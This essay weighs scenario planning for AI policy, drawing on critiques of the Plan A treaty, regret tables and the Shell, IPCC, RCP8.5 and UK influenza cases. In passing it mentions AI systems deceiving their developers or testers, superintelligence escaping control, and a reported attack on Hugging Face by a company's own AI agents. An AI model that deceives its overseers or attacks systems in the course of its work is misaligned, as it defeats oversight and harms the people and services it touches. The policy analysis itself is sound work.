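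*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026) argues that a stress test can't simply assume the political change the policy depends on. The terms that would attract China, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to refuse. A deal that preserved a large American lead would look to Beijing like an attempt to hold China back. Inspections can show whether a country is keeping to an agreement, but they don't give it a reason to sign one. The objection is strong because it uses the team's own standard. A scenario in which every actor follows its incentives should explain why an American president would give up the lead.

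The team does not claim that adoption is likely. The same essay reports that individual authors gave Plan A a 3–15% chance and estimated a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing Kokotajlo's late-July interview, give a range of 5–20% for Plan A "or something like it" and report that he put the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it happened. Lawfare also describes a podcast in which he explained why he had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt it.

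A plan with a low chance of adoption can still be worth pursuing if trying for it does little harm. Suppose catastrophe has a 50% chance without the deal and a 15% chance with it, and a campaign raises the chance of a deal from 9% to 10%. The campaign lowers the risk by 0.35 percentage points, which could justify a large budget. However, this calculation requires the kind of probabilities that scenario methods were supposed to make unnecessary.

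In *Superintelligence soon*, James Pethokoukis (2026), who writes about economic growth, thought the economic argument in *AI 2040* was weak even for readers who accept its account of the technology. In the scenario, the economy eventually doubles in size about once a year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. Pethokoukis proposed that if a key premise of a scenario is plainly absurd, readers can reasonably treat the whole scenario as absurd, much as courts sometimes let a jury disregard all the testimony of a witness who has lied about one important fact.

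*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* already considers a version of this criticism. It agrees that the growth figures are probably too optimistic, but argues that slower growth would not change the recommendations much. It also says the strongest point against the scenario is the speed at which AI spreads through the economy.

Pethokoukis's rule suits witnesses better than scenarios. A jury often has to trust a witness because it can't check what they saw, but readers can change a scenario's growth rate and see what else changes. If the economy grew by 5% a year, inspectors could still count chips, and an AI that deceived its developers would still be dangerous. But growth also pays for the income that replaces people's wages and gives both countries a reason to stay in the deal, so much slower growth would probably make the deal harder to sustain. The criticism therefore weakens the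 forecast that the deal would last more than it weakens the case for attempting one.

Plan A as a whole is not a robust policy. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* takes the danger very seriously, yet says it would be a very large mistake to adopt such a disruptive plan if superintelligence was never going to arrive before 2050. The writer Ramez Naam objects that its controls on computing are "a recipe for authoritarianism", a harm that people would suffer whether or not the danger was real. The full plan belongs with the option of restricting in the regret table.

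Some of the plan's early steps are closer to preparation. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* rejects the grand bargain but supports research on verification, crisis hotlines and stronger domestic regulators. The team's critics and supporters could therefore fund the same laboratory to develop inspection equipment, even though they disagree about whether anyone will sign the treaty. Rodriguez and Cox report that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion.

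### Policies that help even if the risk is negligible

Narayanan and Kapoor think probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they recommend measures that would help on balance even if the risk were negligible, such as early-warning systems, whistleblower protection and requirements to report harmful incidents. Buterin similarly supports secure hardware, better cryptography and protection against pandemics because they are "clearly worth doing in both worlds", meaning a world where superintelligence comes soon and one where AI is an ordinary technology.

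Suppose a programme to clean indoor air prevents enough ordinary illness to leave society better off by 2 in the slow future, and reduces the loss in the fast future from 100 to 70. The programme is better than doing nothing in both futures, so a government should adopt it whatever the probability of fast AI.

Choosing between two useful programmes is harder. If the government can afford either clean air or the preparations in the earlier table, but not both, the expected losses are −2 + 72p for clean air and 5 + 35p for preparing, so clean air is better only when p is below about 19%. If the government adopted only policies that help even when p is zero, it would always choose clean air, even if fast AI were almost certain.

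*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* makes this objection to Buterin's list, arguing that the measures are good but would not be enough against a superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right to demand that governments justify restrictions publicly, even if the policies this demand allows turn out to be inadequate.

Some policies that look safe have drawbacks in only one of the two futures. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open models partly because they spread power, but acknowledge that measures of this kind could make a superintelligence harder to control. A planner who considers only the ordinary future would miss that drawback.

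### Who chooses the futures?

The main objection to all these methods is that choosing which futures to consider is already a judgement about probability. Adding a third future to the regret table shows how much this choice matters. In that future, AI is very hard to control, and even restrictions prevent only about half of the damage.

| Policy | Slow AI | Fast AI | Uncontrollable AI | Largest regret |
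|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Prepare | 5 | 40 | 950 | 450 |
| Restrict | 40 | 10 | 500 | 40 |

Restricting now has by far the smallest maximum regret, whether the new future has a 10% chance or a one-in-a-billion chance. If the planner instead removed both dangerous futures, doing nothing would be best. Whoever chooses the list of futures can often control the recommendation, because minimising the largest regret ignores how unlikely a listed future is and leaving a future out treats its probability as zero.

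Scenario planners usually rely on experts to choose their scenarios. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British Government Office for Science (GO-Science), uses research and expert judgement to combine six important uncertainties into five scenarios. Convergence Analysis, a research group that recommends scenario planning for AI, describes a more elaborate study by Kilian and colleagues. They listed 14 uncertainties with 47 possible values in all, which gave more than 15 million combinations. They then asked experts how likely each value was, and used a computer to find four scenarios that represented clusters of the answers. Convergence Analysis points out that these scenarios are only as good a guide to the future as the expert forecasts used to produce them.

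Hua and Belfield asked how well European competition law would work as AI develops. Their five factors produced 486 combinations, so instead of choosing among them, they mostly examined each factor separately. This is manageable, but it can miss important interactions. For example, a planner who considers speed and control separately wouldn't see that AGI within five years might be welcome if AI is easy to control but disastrous if it isn't.

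Robust decision making reduces the problem because a computer can test thousands of combinations, so nobody has to pick a few. But the modellers still choose the equations and the range of each input. If their model contains no way for an AI to deceive its testers, no run will show a testing programme failing for that reason. The share of runs in which a policy fails also depends on these choices, so it is not the probability that the policy will fail. For example, AGI arrives by the end of 2030 in 4% of runs if the modellers spread its arrival evenly over 2027 to 2126, and in 40% if they spread it evenly over 2027 to 2036.

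RAND's advice to consider "plausible" scenarios has the same difficulty, since calling a scenario implausible means judging its probability too low to bother with. Sarma and colleagues also rely on evidence about likelihood when they say governments should treat the shift towards earlier AGI forecasts as a real signal.

The objection therefore defeats any claim that planners can do without probabilities altogether. Scenarios can still show planners which probabilities they need and how precise those have to be. Suppose fast AI has a 30% chance and slow AI a 70% chance if AI is controllable. Across those two futures, preparing has an average loss of 15.5 and restricting has one of 31. In the uncontrollable future, restricting is better by 450. If q is the probability of that future, restricting has the lower expected loss when

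450q > 15.5(1 − q),

or when q is above about 3.3%. Planners can then ask forecasters whether uncontrollable AI is more or less likely than that, instead of asking for an exact figure. Convergence Analysis recommends using scenarios in this way, to find the questions that are worth forecasting.

For AI, even that question may be too hard to answer. The extinction estimates already discussed range from the superforecasters' 0.38% to Hubinger's more than 10%, and people who differ that much would disagree about whether to restrict. But in this example preparing is better than doing nothing at every value of q, so a government could begin to prepare before they agreed.

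## What happened when other fields planned around scenarios?

Oil companies, climate scientists and governments planned around scenarios for decades before *AI 2027*, usually without saying how likely each one was. Supporters of scenario planning most often cite Shell, whose planners described an oil crisis before one began in October 1973.

### Shell and the oil shock

In 1965 Shell introduced a planning system that forecast its business six years ahead. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) reports that executives shut it down in the early 1970s because its forecasts were often wrong and many of Shell's commitments lasted much longer than six years. Shell's planners, led by Ted Newland and the economist Pierre Wack, began to write alternative futures instead, a method they had learned partly from the American strategist Herman Kahn.

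Wack admits in *Scenarios* (1985) that the first set of scenarios was of little use. It varied obvious uncertainties, such as economic growth and the taxes that oil-producing countries charged, and managers couldn't see what to do with it. His team then asked what each producing country would want. Saudi Arabia would soon earn more than its government could usefully spend, and oil in the ground would keep its value better than money in a bank. Indonesia needed the money but had much less oil. Wack concluded that the countries able to meet the West's growing demand for oil would have good reason not to.

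In September 1972 the team presented six scenarios to Shell's top managers.

| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| A1 | Oil runs short, and private companies deal with the shortage |
| A2 | Oil runs short, and governments intervene |
| A3 | Oil runs short, and nobody finds a solution |
| B1 | Ten years of low economic growth keep demand within supply |
| B2 | Producers and consumers compromise, and the world muddles through |
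| B3 | Producers supply all the oil that anyone wants |

The planners thought the A scenarios were much more likely. They wrote the B scenarios mainly to show managers what would have to happen for their optimism to be justified. B3, which the team called "three miracles", required huge discoveries in every oil region, producers willing to pump as much as consumers wanted, and no war or accident while there was no spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff gave each region a 30% chance of yielding enough. If there were five independent regions, the chance of all five doing so would be 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. This calculation casts doubt on the optimistic scenario, whereas critics of AI scenarios multiply probabilities to cast doubt on a disaster.

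Wack estimated that no more than a third of Shell's main decision centres acted on these scenarios. In 1973 his team tried again, treating a disruption as certain and only its timing, size and consequences as unknown. It also wrote two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early. The team warned the exploration business that it would lose most of its concessions, and the refining and transport businesses that demand would grow slowly. Shell also gave its national companies more freedom to choose their responses. In October, Arab producers cut output and imposed an embargo, and oil prices roughly quadrupled.

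Shell's planners correctly expected oil prices to rise, but they expected the disruption in 1975 and underestimated the price. Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, reports that the highest price in the January 1973 scenarios was $6.15 a barrel. A year later the official price was nearly $12. Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in 1974, also describes an earlier Shell study that took a "probabilistic approach" to the future cost of oil. Its probabilities were little help to planners because it considered no price above $2.75 for 1975, a range that excluded the actual price.

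The scenarios also encouraged at least one expensive mistake. In a 1971 scenario, coal and nuclear power grew and took market share from oil, and Shell's head of planning later said that his team's work had led directly to investments in both. In 1973 Shell bought half of a company that was developing a nuclear reactor. Shell later concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably, and its partner bought out its share in 1981.

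Much of the evidence for the benefits of scenario planning comes from Shell or its former planners. A book by Shell (2013) about 40 years of its scenarios lists the 1973 oil shock as a "scenario success". An article in strategy+business credits scenarios with warning Shell's directors about the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979 and the price collapse of 1986. Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, says it is questionable whether the scenarios led to better strategy or higher profits. Former members of the scenario team also donated the main public archive, which makes Shell's account hard to check independently. Andersson (2021), in *Ghost in a Shell*, says that Shell paid the historians who wrote its corporate history. She argues that Shell also used the scenarios to persuade governments and the public that large oil companies should keep their place in the world economy.

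The records do contain some support for Shell's account. *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* (Turnbull, 2022) found evidence in Wack's papers that the scenarios influenced the company, and evidence in government archives that they influenced British energy policy. But other oil companies had also warned governments about shortages.

The most credible doubts come from two insiders: Wilkinson, who spent nearly a decade on Shell's scenario team, and Kupers, who was a senior executive there. They interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the team and found "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating events better than its rivals. They thought scenarios about a particular country or project had improved decisions, while the global ones helped only indirectly, for example by getting managers to question their assumptions. The scenarios probably helped Shell's managers understand the embargo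 faster when it came, but nobody has shown how much money that saved.

### Should climate scenarios have probabilities?

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions. They differed in population, economic growth and technology, but none included new climate policies. The IPCC called all 40 equally sound and gave none a probability. The next year it used them to project between 1.4°C and 5.8°C of warming from 1990 to 2100.

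Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected in *Nature* in 2001 that climate scenarios were published without probabilities. A government deciding how high to build flood defences needs to know whether warming of 5.8°C is a remote possibility or quite likely. Schneider argued that if experts didn't estimate the probabilities, less knowledgeable users would make their own estimates.

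Users could reach very different answers from the same range. If one planner treats every amount of warming between 1.4°C and 5.8°C as equally likely, the chance of more than 4.5°C is 1.3 ÷ 4.4, or about 30%. If another planner assumes that the probability peaks in the middle of the range and falls steadily to zero at both ends, the chance is about 17%. Both planners could say that they had used the IPCC's projections, although neither figure comes from the IPCC.

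Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, defended the omission in the same journal. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated experiments and measured frequencies, which do not exist for the future of society. They feared that experts would invent probabilities and so hide how uncertain everyone was.

Their argument is strong against treating such numbers as measurements, but weaker against treating them as degrees of belief. Emissions also depend on what governments decide after reading the forecast. But the IPCC could have avoided much of that problem by giving probabilities that assumed no new climate policy, which its scenarios already assumed.

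Schneider's prediction came true within weeks. In July 2001 the climate scientists Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper published a 90% range for warming of 1.7–4.9°C in *Science*. To calculate it, they assumed the IPCC's emissions scenarios were equally likely. They stated this assumption, so other researchers could dispute it, but many later users of climate scenarios were less explicit.

### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

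In 2011 climate researchers introduced four new pathways for greenhouse gases. They named each after the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that the gases would trap in 2100. The highest was RCP8.5. Keywan Riahi and colleagues, who developed it, assumed a large population, slow income growth, modest technical progress and no climate policy. Its emissions were higher than those in about nine in ten of the no-policy scenarios published by then.

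Several things made RCP8.5 look like the expected future. The other three pathways all included some effort to limit emissions, so researchers comparing action with inaction often set the lowest pathway against RCP8.5. Riahi and colleagues had used the words "business as usual" to describe it. A pathway with strong warming is also useful in research because its effects stand out clearly from natural variation in the weather. The IPCC had said that emissions without further efforts would lead to an outcome between RCP6.0 and RCP8.5, but many papers and news reports used only the upper figure.

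Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised this habit in *Nature* in January 2020. RCP8.5 leads to nearly 5°C of warming by 2100, whereas they thought existing policies would lead to about 3°C. Coal use would also have to increase fivefold this century under RCP8.5, although it had been roughly flat for several years. Hausfather and Peters wanted researchers to call RCP8.5 an unlikely worst case and to say how likely each pathway was. They also warned that exaggerating the danger could make people think cutting emissions was hopeless.

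Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied that year that RCP8.5 was still the best match for total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005, to within 1%, and that they expected it to remain a good match until mid-century. Hausfather and Peters answered that the match depended heavily on land-use emissions, and that fossil fuel emissions were already falling below the pathway. The close match to past emissions is also weak evidence for RCP8.5, because the four pathways differ mainly after 2020.

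A better defence of RCP8.5 is that the climate could warm that much even if people emit less. Thawing permafrost could release more carbon than expected, for example, or forests could absorb less. In 2021 the IPCC said that emissions as high as RCP8.5 had a low likelihood, but it did not rule out such feedbacks raising greenhouse gas concentrations to similar levels.

Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the scenarios for the next round of climate modelling, lowered the top of the emissions range. They judged the old high-emissions pathway implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emissions. They still included a high scenario and did not assign numerical probabilities. But calling a pathway implausible is a judgement about its probability, so the experts now supply some of what Schneider had asked for.

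RCP8.5 may still have been plausible in 2011. Renewable energy became cheaper partly because governments subsidised it, some of them out of concern about climate change. The researchers' mistake was to keep presenting the pathway as the expected future after the evidence had changed.

### Britain's influenza plan

The British government's pandemic plan before Covid-19 was for influenza. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, its chair, Heather Hallett, concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

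The government's risk assessments relied on a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each type of emergency. Its 2017 public risk register gave very different figures for influenza and a new infectious disease.

| Risk | People with symptoms | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza pandemic | Up to half the population | 20,000–750,000 |
| Emerging infectious disease | Several thousand | Up to 100 |

Covid-19 was an emerging infectious disease that killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. The influenza scenario was therefore about the right size, but planners had applied it to only one kind of virus. The government's only pandemic strategy, from 2011, assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading. Officials who assume this have little reason to build a system for testing and tracing millions of people, or to work out when a lockdown would be justified. Hallett found that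 the strategy paid too little attention to preventing spread and to the economic and social effects of the response. Ministers largely abandoned it when Covid-19 arrived.

Planners had good reason to think about other viruses. SARS, another coronavirus, had spread to many countries in 2003, and in 2016 British health officials held an exercise simulating an outbreak of MERS, a related disease. The exercise raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing that became urgent in 2020. The government had considered a scenario closer to what happened, but had built little of what the exercise suggested it would need.

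The influenza plan did help in some ways. Officials had drafted emergency legislation for an influenza pandemic and used it as a basis for the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed in March 2020. Hospitals received masks and gloves from a stockpile meant for influenza, though it contained no gowns. Some of the most useful preparation was not specific to influenza. After earlier outbreaks, researchers had prepared a study of hospital patients that they could start for any serious new infection, and it was recruiting people with Covid-19 by February 2020.

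Hallett wanted the government to stop relying on a single worst case for each risk and to assess a wider range of scenarios, as robust decision making does. She also recommended regular national exercises and outside experts to challenge official thinking. A wider range would have helped only if officials had also built what the additional scenarios required.

### Does scenario planning improve decisions?

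Scenario planning is popular, but that doesn't show it works. Wilkinson and Kupers cite a survey by the consultancy Bain in which 65% of companies expected to use it in 2011. They also cite a survey of 77 large firms by René Rohrbeck and Jan Oliver Schwarz, which found that efforts to study the future helped firms notice change, respond to it and learn. But surveys like this depend largely on managers' opinions of their own work, and people who have spent months on a project tend to think it was worthwhile.

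In a 2023 review of earlier reviews, published in *Futures*, Kathya Cordova-Pozo and Etiënne Rouwette found that the term "scenario planning" covers several types of exercise with different aims, and that evidence of effectiveness is limited. An afternoon workshop and a year of computer modelling can both count as scenario planning, so a good result for one is weak evidence for the other. A review of reviews also can't be stronger than the original studies, many of which describe a single organisation without a comparison.

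Experiments provide better evidence about how people think. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that management students who used scenario planning were less affected by how a problem was worded and made better decisions. This fits Schoemaker's finding that several contrasting scenarios can reduce overconfidence. However, Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, describe the evidence that scenario planning counters bias as mixed. Classroom experiments also leave out pressures that real planners face, such as having to defend a factory they have already built or persuade a minister to pay for a stockpile.

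Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum tried to measure the effect on profits by assessing how well firms' methods for studying the future suited their needs in 2008, then looking at the firms' results in 2015. The best-prepared firms were 33% more profitable than average. The seven-year gap makes it less likely that managers credited their methods after a good year, but well-run firms may both plan better and earn higher profits for other reasons. The study also covered much more than scenarios.

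A convincing study would have to be very large. Suppose scenario planning raises a firm's chance of coming through a major shock in good condition from 50% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need nearly 400 firms that used scenarios and as many that didn't, all hit by a shock. If a firm has a one-in-15 chance of such a shock each year, a five-year study would need about 1,300 firms in each group. The lack of good evidence therefore doesn't show that scenario planning fails, because researchers could easily miss a benefit large enough to pay for the planning many times over.

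### Which lessons apply to AI?

AI scenarios can be misread the way RCP8.5 was. Readers treated that extreme pathway as the expected one, and newspapers did something similar when they took the title of *AI 2027* as a confident date. Writers can reduce the problem by stating roughly how likely a scenario's main storyline is and publicly revising that estimate. But people who built a plan on the first version also have to notice the change. The criticism of RCP8.5 took nine years to appear in *Nature*, which would be too slow for an AI plan that could be out of date within a year.

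Climate projections rest on tested physics, and AI scenarios have nothing like it. In a 2020 paper, Hausfather and three colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, made between 1970 and 2007, with observed warming. Ten matched. Some of the others failed because the modellers had guessed wrongly about future emissions and other influences on the climate. When Hausfather and colleagues corrected for those guesses, 14 of the 17 matched, so the physics was often right even when the assumptions about society were wrong.

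A study of how 4°C of warming would affect wheat can remain useful even if the RCP8.5 emissions scenario never happens. A reader of *AI 2027* can't separate its consequences from its timeline in the same way. Researchers could enter the real supply of chips into a model and check its predictions for test scores, but no tested theory predicts from test scores whether an AI will deceive its developers, so a planner who corrects the dates still can't rely on the consequences.

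Schneider wanted experts to estimate how likely different paths for society were, while much of the rest of a climate forecast could be based on physics. AI forecasts would depend on expert judgment for both parts, so the danger of false precision is greater. But if a forecast left out probabilities, readers would still assume their own.

The lesson from Britain's influenza plan applies to AI even without a physical model. A government that had prepared only for China's theft of model weights in *AI 2027* would have had little ready for July's attack on Hugging Face by an American company's own agents. Emergency contacts at AI companies and a duty to report incidents would help in both cases. Pandemic planners could have considered a wider range of scenarios by looking at past outbreaks, but AI planners have far fewer cases to learn from.

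AI planners can borrow some of Wack's method. They can count the data centres under construction, as he counted oil reserves, and ask what each company and government stands to gain. This could help them predict who will race to build AI and who might accept a treaty. It helps much less with predicting the goals of a future AI, because planners can't yet study that AI the way Wack could study Saudi Arabia's needs.
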